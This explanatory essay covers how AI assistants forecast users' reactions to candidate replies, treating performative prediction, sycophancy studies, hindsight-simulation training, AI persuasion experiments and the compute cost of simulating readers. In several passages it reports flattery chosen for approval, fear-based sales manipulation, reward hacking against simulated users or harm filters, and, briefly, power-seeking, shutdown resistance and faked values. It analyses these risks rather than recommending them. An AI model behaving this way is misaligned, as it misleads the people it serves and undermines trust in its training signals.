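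An assistant can avoid most of this circularity by predicting what would happen if it sent each candidate reply, and then choosing one, without predicting its own choice. "If I call her decision brave, she has a 9 percent chance of resigning this week" can still be true after the assistant decides to ask about her savings instead. Judging a finished draft works the same way, because the words are fixed. If the assistant revises the draft, the old forecast still applies to the old draft, but the revised draft needs a new forecast.

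The circularity returns when the forecast covers later turns, because the assistant will also use forecasts to choose its later replies. A program can remove this circularity by working backwards from a fixed stopping point. If the simulation ends with the assistant's third reply, the program first finds the best third reply for each way the conversation might have gone. It then uses those results to choose the second reply, and finally chooses the first.

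### Forecasts that change the recipient

A forecast about the painter can also affect the painter. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank expects a customer to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be the settings of a predictive model, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of people and outcomes that results when decisions follow that model. If $\ell(Z; \theta)$ is the model's error on a case $Z$, its performative risk is

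$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z; \theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes that this one produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(Z; \theta)\big]$$

The test for stability compares all models on the same people, while the test for optimality compares each model on the people as they would be if that model were in use. In general, neither property implies the other, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out.

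This example adapts one by Perdomo and colleagues, with invented numbers. Some users who announce a bold plan mention that they are sleeping badly. If the assistant treated these users like everyone else, 70 percent would give up the plan within a month. The assistant predicts a probability $f$ that such a user will give up. The higher $f$ is, the more the assistant treats these users as fragile, by stressing the dangers and telling them nobody would blame them for stopping. The share who actually give up is $0.7 + 0.2(f - 0.5)$.

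| Forecast | Share who give up | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (from data collected before the assistant existed) | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 (optimal) | 0.767 | 0.183 |

If the developer starts with 0.70 and retrains on the results, the forecast rises to 0.74, then to 0.748, and settles at 0.75, where it matches the records perfectly. But five of every 75 people who gave up did so only because of how the assistant treated them, which the records don't show. The "optimal" forecast is worse for users. It overstates how many will give up, but its influence also makes people more predictable, which improves its accuracy by more than the overstatement reduces it. Both terms describe how well the model predicts, not whether the user should have given up.

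Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on people. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends convergence to any algorithm that keeps learning from new cases and whose average regret, the gap between its error and the best fixed model's, shrinks to zero. A developer who keeps updating an assistant on its users' behaviour could therefore reach a stable point without intending to.

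*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) cites evidence that language models already give less accurate answers to users who seem less knowledgeable. If those users make worse decisions as a result, their decisions will appear to confirm the model's estimate of their knowledge.

An assistant can reduce the problem by forecasting the effect of each reply on the user, instead of first classifying the user as fragile. But it would need data on how people who seem fragile respond to plain speaking, which it won't have if its replies to them have always been gentle.

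### One forecast, several purposes

A forecast of the painter's reaction doesn't determine what the assistant should say. Suppose a company that sells courses for artists runs the assistant, and that the assistant makes these predictions (the numbers are invented):

| Candidate reply | How pleased she will be (0 to 1) | Chance that she understands the risk | Chance that she buys the course |
|---|---|---|---|
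| "Great idea, you were made for this." | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| "It's a big step. Would your savings carry you through a slow year?" | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| "Most painters can't live off their work." | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| "Painters who fail never learned to sell. Our course starts tomorrow." | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

An assistant that maximises her pleasure picks "Great idea", which is flattery. One that maximises sales picks the last reply, which manipulates her by using her fear of failure to sell her something. A tactful assistant might consider only replies that give her at least an 80 percent chance of understanding the risk, and pick the most pleasant of those, which is the question about savings. All three use the same forecast, and a more accurate one would help each of them. Street likewise notes that the ability to infer what people think can make explanations clearer and deception easier.

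Choosing the reply with the best forecast also favors replies whose forecasts are too high. Suppose ten replies are equally good, but the forecast of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The highest forecast will on average be about 1.5 units too high. With a hundred replies, it will be about 2.5 units too high. Training on the reactions of a simulated person can have a stronger effect, because the model tries many thousands of replies and learns which kinds the simulation overrates. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the small model for a simulated user's final emotion score, it learned to give much more praise, and the score can't show whether real users would have welcomed it.

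### Feedback after the outcome

Even a perfect simulation of approval would have this problem, because real people also approve of things that turn out badly. A person who rates advice before acting on it has to guess the outcome, and the advice can influence that guess.

Liang and colleagues express this as the difference between two values. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $b(s \mid z)$ what the user then believes about the state of the world $s$, and $P^W(s)$ what a separate world model predicts. If $EU(s, z)$ is the expected utility of what the user goes on to do, the foresight and hindsight values are

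$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

In an invented example, a painter considering leaving her job has a 20 percent chance of earning a living from her work. Resigning is worth 1 if she succeeds and −1 if she fails, and staying is worth 0. Praise from the model raises her own estimate to 80 percent, so she resigns, and her rating right after the conversation reflects an expected value of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. At the true odds, resigning has an expected value of −0.6, which is worse than the 0 she would have had if an honest reply had kept her in her job. She would therefore rate the praise higher than the honest reply right after the conversation, but lower, on average, in hindsight.

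RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), the method behind the shopping chatbot with delayed ratings, simulates outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people come to harm to collect ratings would be unethical. The chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, but the customer couldn't. The researchers also used the method for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training on each task.

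In their study with 200 people, Liang and colleagues also measured what participants gained. They scored a purchase without the required feature as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. The average was −0.16 with the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight. With the hindsight chatbot, people who gave higher ratings right after the conversation had usually done better. The researchers found no significant relationship with the immediate-feedback chatbot, so even a perfect forecast of its ratings would have been little help in predicting whether people had bought the right product.

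The effects of training carried over slightly to other tasks. On one test of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), where lower is better, the untrained model scored 0.685, the immediate-feedback version 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because the chatbot can't influence its predictions. If the world model gave the painter a 40 percent chance instead of 20, praise from the chatbot wouldn't change that figure. This removes the incentive to mislead her about her chances, but errors in the world model can still cause harm. If it gave her a 60 percent chance, resigning would have a simulated value of 0.2, and training would reward the chatbot for persuading her to resign.

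The shop was also an easy case. Participants chose from a few fixed actions, the chatbot's answers were written in advance, and one sentence could reveal whether a television had 8K resolution. The results of a resignation, by contrast, take months to appear and depend on many other people. The researchers acknowledge that complex situations like this would need a more adaptive simulation.

### What flattery does to people

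*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including the now old GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

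They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than the other group did and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, the effect didn't depend significantly on whether the reply was warm or whether people thought a human had written it. A label saying "written by AI" would therefore probably not protect the painter.

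The experiments compared two chatbots, so they don't show what people would have thought without either. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. One possible explanation, from the study's preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. In the painter's case, that person would be the partner who shares the rent.

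Participants still rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A model that selected replies by accurately forecasting approval would therefore select the sycophantic ones, even though they made people less willing to apologise.

The effects can also build up. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users of sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between styles of reply, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because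 its advice was better. A system that aims to make people feel understood could therefore change whom they turn to, even if its forecast for each reply was correct.

### Persuasion without a forecast

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In its main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

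The researchers also tested real donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI seems to have won by making many checkable claims, about 37 per conversation, rather than by understanding people better. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

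In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the policy experiments to rate the proposals again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A small, temporary shift in someone's opinion about policy may matter little, but someone who resigns from a job may not be able to reverse the decision when the enthusiasm fades.

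The results suggest that an assistant can be very persuasive without a detailed forecast of the recipient. They don't show that it would try to persuade anyone unprompted, because the researchers had instructed it to persuade by giving information. An earlier study with nearly 77,000 participants found that developers can finetune very small models to persuade as well as huge ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

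### Whether a model should steer by its effects

The argument for choosing replies by their effects is that ignoring foreseeable effects is negligent. If a doctor knows that a patient will misread "take as needed" as "take as much as you like", she should write something else. Since people often follow a chatbot's advice, a developer can't excuse a harmful reply by pointing out that every sentence was true.

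The opposing argument is that a system indifferent to its effects has less reason to manipulate anyone. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on an online forum, separates three properties that people often confuse. A model may not think about the future, may not value the future, or may choose its output without regard to what that output causes. The essay calls the third property consequence-blindness. Wu and colleagues use the same term for a different property, judging a request by how it sounds. A model could understand exactly how dangerous a request is and still be indifferent to the effects of its answer.

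According to the essay, pretraining rewards thinking ahead, since a model can better predict the next move in a chess game if it considers the moves that might follow. But pretraining doesn't reward influencing the future, because the training text already exists and no prediction can change it. Suppose that people in the training text always answer "thanks" when they hear "brave", but answer questions in all sorts of ways. Writing "brave" more often would make the next message easier to predict, but a model would gain nothing from doing so during pretraining, because it is scored against the existing text. The "optimal" forecaster of fragile users, by contrast, became more accurate by changing people.

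A model that ignored its effects would also have no reason to seek power, resist being shut down or pretend to share its developer's values as a means to some further end. The essay concedes that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model that predicts how a con artist would write to the painter will produce a manipulative message, even though the model gains nothing from it. Language models also write a growing share of training text, so that text is no longer independent of what models do. And a model may not learn the indifference to its effects that its training rewards.

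A predictor whose output goes to real people can also cause what it predicts. If an assistant predicts that it will talk the painter out of resigning, and writes whatever fits that prediction, the prediction works like a goal because it shapes the replies that make it come true. Describing a system as "only predicting" is therefore little reassurance if people read and act on its predictions.

The essay's argument applies best to models that have only been pretrained. Developers also train chat assistants on people's ratings, so these assistants already choose words partly for one effect on people, their immediate approval. For these assistants, the choice is mostly about which effects should count and how strongly to pursue them.

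### Forecasts as a filter

One compromise is to use forecasts only to reject replies. The assistant might discard any reply that has more than a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm or leaving the recipient with an important false belief, and choose among the rest as it would have done without the forecast. If $q$ is the total probability of the discarded replies, each remaining reply has the new probability

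$$P'(r \mid c) = \frac{P(r \mid c)}{1 - q}$$

Using the forecast only to filter out bad replies limits how much an error in the forecast can matter. Suppose the assistant would give a manipulative reply with probability 0.001 before filtering, and the forecast wrongly rates that reply as the best possible one. If the filter discards 20 percent of replies, the probability rises only to 0.00125. If the assistant instead generates 1,000 candidates and sends the one with the best forecast, there is a 63 percent chance that the manipulative reply is among them and gets sent.

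The limit disappears if the developer trains the model on whether its replies pass the filter. The model could then learn to write replies whose harm the forecast underestimates, just as it could learn to please a simulated user.

A filter also needs a standard for harm. If a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, a friendly reply that ignores the dose causes no new harm, but the assistant ought to warn them. The developer could count a reply as harmful if a much better one was available. However, the stricter this rule is, the closer the filter comes to choosing the reply with the best forecast.

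Another compromise is for the assistant to choose the wording most likely to give the painter an accurate understanding, without trying to influence whether she resigns. This would rule out "Great idea" if the assistant has doubts. The assistant still wouldn't be neutral, because it decides which facts to mention, and an accurate list of painters who went bankrupt could still frighten her out of a good plan. One check is whether the reply would still work if she knew why the assistant had chosen it. A gently worded question about savings would probably pass this check, while praise intended to keep her using the app probably wouldn't.

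The filter is safer than maximising the forecast partly because it gives up some of the benefit. If "That's a brave decision" has a 4 percent chance of misleading the painter, the filter lets it through, and an assistant already inclined to make that remark will usually make it, even if it predicts that the question about savings would help her more.

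## What the prediction costs in computation

Even an assistant that uses forecasts only to reject bad replies needs a forecast for every reply it considers. If it forecasts by simulation, the user will never see most of the text it writes. How much it writes depends on how many replies it compares, how many possible readers it simulates, and how far ahead it predicts.

### Counting the simulated text

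Let $N$ be the number of candidate replies and $M$ the number of simulated readers who receive each one. Let $H$ be the number of turns simulated after the reply, counting both the reader's and the assistant's, and $L$ the average number of tokens in a turn. If each simulated conversation follows a single path, the total number of tokens is

$$T = NL + NMHL$$

The first term covers the drafts and the second covers the simulated turns. With four candidates, ten readers, four turns and 300 tokens per turn, the model writes 1,200 tokens of drafts and 48,000 tokens of simulation. The total of 49,200 tokens is as much text as 164 ordinary replies of 300 tokens.

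The program could also explore several continuations at each turn, since the painter might answer "brave" with thanks, with a worry or with a date. If there are $B$ branches per turn, the first turn has $B$ versions, the second $B^2$, and so on:

$$T = NL + NML \sum_{h=1}^{H} B^h$$

With three branches at each turn, the sum is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 instead of 4. The simulation grows to 1.44 million tokens, about 4,800 times the length of one reply. About two thirds of those tokens are in the fourth turn, which is furthest from the words the assistant is choosing. The event graph that Sun and colleagues use to trace effects on society grows in the same way. With $b$ consequences per event and a depth of $d$, its size is on the order of $b^d$.

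ToMAgent's lookahead is small by comparison. For one training decision, Hwang and colleagues needed two hypotheses, four candidate lines, up to 16 simulated turns and eight goal scores. That is at most 30 generations, or 46 if the simulated speakers write down their thoughts before each turn.

Using more computation did not reliably help. Four hypotheses instead of two doubled the number of candidates but raised a small model's average score only from 4.01 to 4.11. Three lines per hypothesis instead of two lowered the score to 3.81, while four raised it to 4.18.

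### Reading, money and waiting

The formula counts only the tokens the model writes, but the model also has to read the conversation so far before each turn. If the painter's conversation is already 2,000 tokens long and the model rereads everything before each simulated turn, the example without branching requires 448,000 tokens of reading, nine times as much as the writing. About 91 percent of this is text the model has read before, because all forty simulated conversations begin with the same text and each grows by one turn at a time.

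Caching avoids most of the repetition by storing the results of reading a text. Anthropic charges between 2.5 and 10 percent of the normal input price to reuse stored text, depending on the model. Storing it for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's price list. At the 10 percent rate, storing a text and reusing it once costs 1.35 times the normal price, compared with 2 times for reading it twice without caching.

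For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of input, $1 for cached input, $12.50 for storing text in the cache, and $50 for output. GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much and GPT-6 Luna a hundredth. The table applies these prices to the painter's conversation. It assumes that the program finds every repeated passage in the cache:

| | Tokens written | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
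| One reply, no simulation | 300 | $0.035 | $0.007 | $0.00035 |
| Simulation without branching | 49,200 | $3.36 | $0.67 | $0.034 |
| Simulation with three branches | 1,441,200 | $92.20 | $18.44 | $0.92 |

Without caching, the simulation in the second row would cost $6.94 on Astra. These are prices for outside customers, so a developer running its own model may pay less. But the table leaves out some work, such as judging how each simulated conversation turned out. Reasoning before each turn would also add to the cost because, as OpenAI points out, higher reasoning effort can increase the number of tokens, though the price per token stays the same.

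The delay depends on how much of the work can run at the same time. At 100 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes 3 seconds. If the turns ran one after another, the simulation without branching would take just over 8 minutes and the branched one about 4 hours. With enough hardware to run all the simulated conversations at once, either simulation would take 15 seconds, 3 for the drafts and 3 for each of the four turns, but the branched one would need 3,240 copies of the model running at once for its last turn. More hardware can't shorten the delay much further, because the model can't simulate the painter's answer until it has written the draft.

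Fifteen seconds is a long time in a conversation. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Wait to Reply*, note that pauses between human speakers are often around 0.2 seconds and seldom exceed four. They propose that the model do some of its thinking while the user is still typing. It guesses several messages the user might send and prepares its reasoning and reply for each. When the real message arrives, the program picks the most similar guess and checks the prepared text token by token. It keeps token $z_i$ with probability

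$$\alpha_i = \min\left(1,\; \ell\,\frac{P(z_i \mid \text{real message})}{P(z_i \mid \text{guessed message})}\right)$$

where both probabilities also depend on the conversation and the prepared text so far. The setting $\ell$ is at least 1, and a higher value keeps more of the text. At the first rejected token, the model discards the rest and continues from there. For example, the assistant might have prepared for "I've saved enough for six months" when the painter actually writes "six weeks". It could keep "She has some savings" but would probably have to rewrite "so she can afford to try".

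Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated users and the same assumed speed of 100 tokens per second. These are the results for the model Qwen3.6-27B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning after the message | Accuracy, reasoning in advance | Delay, reasoning after the message | Delay, reasoning in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an object from yes-or-no answers | 78.3% | 81.1% | 82.7% | 2.15 s | 1.03 s |
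| Diagnosing a patient | 35.5% | 46.7% | 47.4% | 2.56 s | 1.43 s |
| Working out what a user wants | 76.4% | 83.0% | 83.7% | 3.04 s | 2.32 s |

The delay fell by about half when the user could only say yes or no, but by only a quarter when the user's wishes were open-ended, as the painter's are. The method shortens the wait but doesn't reduce total computation, because the model also prepares for messages that never arrive. If the painter types one token per second, the default in these experiments, a 25-token message gives the assistant 25 seconds, enough for about eight simulated turns even without parallel hardware.

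### Rare reactions

A rare disaster can decide which reply is best, as with the painter who loses her home, and ten simulated readers are too few to find it reliably. Suppose that "That's a brave decision" does 1 unit of good to each of 999 readers out of 1,000 and 5,000 units of harm to the remaining one. Its average value is about −4 units per reader. A simulation of ten readers drawn at random will miss the reader at risk about 99 percent of the time and estimate the value at +1.

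If a reaction has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once among $M$ independent readers is $1 - (1-p)^M$. To make that chance 95 percent, the program needs

$$M = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a reaction that occurs once in 1,000 readers, $M$ is 2,995. With four candidates and four turns, simulating 3,000 readers takes 14.4 million tokens even without branching. Writing those tokens alone would cost about $720 on GPT-6 Astra. Seeing the reaction once also gives the program little information about how common it is. By the usual statistical standards, the program would need about 23,500 readers for each reply to distinguish one that harms 1 reader in 1,000 from one that harms 2.

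The developer can reduce the computation by simulating vulnerable readers more often than they occur and giving each of them less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If half of the simulated readers are at risk instead of one in 1,000, each at-risk reader gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each other reader a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Twenty readers, ten of each kind, would then be enough to find the average of −4 in the example. But the developer has to know in advance who is at risk and how common they are, so the method can't reveal a danger that nobody thought of.

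Random sampling could reveal such a danger only if the simulator produces the reaction as often as real people do. If it produces the reaction a tenth as often, a sample of 3,000 simulated readers has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one case.

### Errors that more simulation can't fix

Errors build up across steps, as they do across turns. If the program has an 80 percent chance of correctly predicting each of the four steps from interpretation to wider effect, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right in $0.8^4$, or about 41 percent, of cases.

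The errors are probably not independent. If the program wrongly assumes that she is confident, it may get every step wrong for the same reason, so its mistakes would cluster in fewer conversations. Depending on how they cluster, the chance that all four steps are right could be from 20 to 80 percent. The program might also get a step wrong and still recommend the right reply, for example if it predicts relief when she feels pride.

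Simulating several possibilities at each step can help. If the three most likely possibilities include the true one 95 percent of the time at each of four steps, the true path is among those simulated in about 81 percent of cases. But three branches at each of four steps produce 81 paths, and the program needs accurate probabilities for them, or the true path will have little influence on the choice.

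More samples remove only the random part of the error. If the simulator is wrong on average by $b$ and individual results vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared error of an estimate from $M$ readers is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

Suppose 60 percent of real painters would hear "brave" as an endorsement, but the simulator's figure is 80 percent. The root-mean-square error is 0.24 with ten simulated readers and 0.20 with 1,000, and adding more readers can never bring it below 0.20. The extra computation mostly moves the estimate closer to the simulator's incorrect 80 percent. Asking six randomly chosen real painters would give an estimate as accurate as the one from 1,000 simulated readers.

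The Wavelength experiment gives a real example of such a bias, since the models' guesses varied less than people's. *On the Same Wavelength?* took 32 guesses per clue from each commercial model. Taking 3,200 would show more precisely what the model tends to guess, but it wouldn't make the guesses vary as much as people's do. A simulator with this bias is especially likely to miss unusual readers.

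### Moving the work into training

Amortisation spreads the computation used for simulation over every later conversation. Hwang and colleagues built their training data starting with 1,000 partial conversations, so at 30 generations each they needed at most 30,000 generations. Simulating ahead before every reply would reach that number after 1,000 replies. Scoring the simulated conversations cost less than $5, and each training session took about four hours on one GPU. Nobody is waiting for these simulations, so a developer can also use slower, cheaper processing, for which Anthropic offered a 50 percent discount in 2025.

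The trained model still needs one extra call per turn to write down what the characters are thinking. Hwang and colleagues report that it uses an average of only 47 more tokens than the untrained model but takes about 4.5 seconds longer per turn. Generating 47 tokens should take much less time than that, so the token count may leave out the written thoughts.

How much of the benefit remains after training is less clear, because Hwang and colleagues did not compare the trained model with one that looks ahead before each reply. Sun and colleagues tested both approaches, but with different comparisons. They used 12,000 prompts to train their model to make the reply revised after a simulation more probable relative to the first draft. The trained model generally did better than models trained with other kinds of feedback, but its advantage was smaller than the one from running the simulation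 at answer time. On one safety benchmark, 61 percent of its comparisons with a model trained on replies revised without simulation were ties, whereas at most 6 percent of comparisons were ties when the simulation ran at answer time.

Amortisation moves the simulation into training, so it also fixes the forecast before the conversation begins. A model trained on simulated artists may learn to ask about savings, but it hasn't simulated a painter whose landlord is also her gallerist. If the simulated users praised every answer, good or bad, the model will have learned from that praise.

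### Cheap checks and pruning

A system can instead run a check that takes little compute on every message, and run the simulation only when the check triggers it. If the check takes $c_1$ compute, the simulation takes $c_2$, and the check triggers the simulation for a share $q$ of messages, the average compute per message is $c_1 + q\,c_2$. If the simulation takes as much compute as 164 replies and runs for 5 percent of messages, the average is about 8 replies' worth of compute plus the check.

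Ashok and May used their probes to measure how much computation such an arrangement saves, although the step they skipped was written reasoning, not a simulation of a reader. When the probe was confident in its prediction of Llama-3.1-8B's answer, the system skipped the model's reasoning. On 27 text-classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65 percent on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Average accuracy rose slightly, partly because the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions that the model got wrong anyway.

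On datasets absent from the probes' training, the average reduction in computation rose to 81 percent and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. This comparison covers fewer kinds of task, but it may indicate a risk. A probe can become overconfident on unfamiliar messages and skip the step that takes more computation more often, just when that step is most needed.

Probes also differ in how much computation they add. In the study by De Negri and colleagues, an ordinary probe adds almost none because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. They also trained adapted probes, which require a second pass through part of the network. For Apertus, one such probe used 16 of the 32 layers, which added roughly half the computation needed to write each token. It flagged more than twice as many of the tokens just before a repetition loop as the ordinary probe did, but it barely changed how often the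 first alarm came before the loop. The extra pass would therefore have been of little use to a system that needs only one alarm to start a simulation.

Rare harms are a problem for this method too. Suppose that 1,000 replies in a million are dangerous, and that a probe catches 80 percent of them while raising false alarms on 5 percent of the others. It would trigger 50,750 simulations, of which only 800 would concern a dangerous reply, and it would miss 200 dangerous replies. The developer can lower the threshold to miss fewer, but this causes more false alarms. De Negri and colleagues suggest limiting the share of missed cases instead of the share of false alarms when a miss is the worse error, as it can be with harmful content.

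The system can save computation during a simulation by pruning, which means abandoning some branches early. If it keeps only the three most promising paths after each turn, the branched example needs 30 turns per reader (3 + 9 + 9 + 9) instead of 120, or 75 percent fewer. Sun and colleagues recommend pruning unlikely events but did not measure what it saves or loses. They also tried a different search order, which follows one chain of events until it becomes improbable and then goes back to the most likely earlier event, and found similar win rates.

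Pruning the least probable branches would usually remove unlikely but severe outcomes, such as a reader losing her home. Ranking branches by probability times severity is safer, though the program may have to explore a branch before it can estimate its severity. The program can also drop a candidate reply, such as "You'll be bankrupt by spring", if the first few simulated readers all take it badly.

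Using a smaller model can reduce the computation further. GPT-6 Luna is a hundred times cheaper than Astra. In the Foresee and Act experiments, a model much worse at holding the conversation made about equally useful predictions. It is unknown whether this is also true for rare reactions.

### When a simulation is worth running

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general rule for deciding when to stop thinking. They treated each computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. Thinking about a decision is only useful if it could change the decision, so its value is the expected improvement in the choice minus the cost of the computation:

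$$VOC = \mathbb{E}\big[U(r_{\text{after}}) - U(r_{\text{now}})\big] - C$$

$r_{\text{now}}$ is the reply the assistant would send without further thought, and $r_{\text{after}}$ is the reply it would choose after the simulation. $U$ is the value of a reply, judged by what the assistant believes after the simulation, and $C$ is the cost of simulating, including the user's waiting time. The assistant should simulate only while the value of simulating is positive.

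If someone asks how to spell "accommodate", every simulated reader would need the same answer. The simulation can't change the reply, so the computation used to run it is wasted.

The painter's message is harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that "brave" is worth $1 more than the question about savings if the user can afford the risk, and $500 less if they can't. The assistant thinks there is a 90 percent chance that practically everyone who sends this message can afford the risk, and a 10 percent chance that one sender in 100 can't. On average, "brave" is worth about 50 cents more than the question, so the assistant would send it. But if one sender in 100 can't afford the risk, "brave" is worth about $4 less. Finding out which possibility is true would let the assistant avoid that loss, so it would be worth 10 percent of $4, or 40 cents.

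Simulating ten readers without branching costs $3.36 on Astra and 67 cents on Sol, so neither is worth running. Luna costs 3.4 cents, but a simulation of ten readers would usually miss a risk of one in 100. Simulating 300 readers on Luna would detect that risk 95 percent of the time and cost about $1 for four candidates. Only "brave" is in doubt, so the assistant could simulate that candidate alone for about 25 cents. That would be barely worth running, provided the simulator is accurate and the painter doesn't mind the wait. Asking the painter about savings costs a small fraction of a cent, and the assistant would learn about her in particular.

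If a million people send similar messages, a developer can use one simulation to inform the reply to all of them. Learning whether one in 100 of them is at risk is then worth about $400,000, and even the most expensive simulation in the table costs less than $100. It therefore makes sense for the developer to run the large simulations once, for common and risky kinds of message, and to train the model on the results.

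The rule is hard to apply because estimating the value of a simulation also takes computation. Russell and Wefald suggested approximations, such as judging each step as if it were the last. This can stop the process too early, when one more simulated reader wouldn't change the choice but a hundred might. Letting the model decide isn't reliable either, since in Christian and Mazor's tests GPT-4.1 usually failed to consult a blinded copy of itself, even when it needed one.
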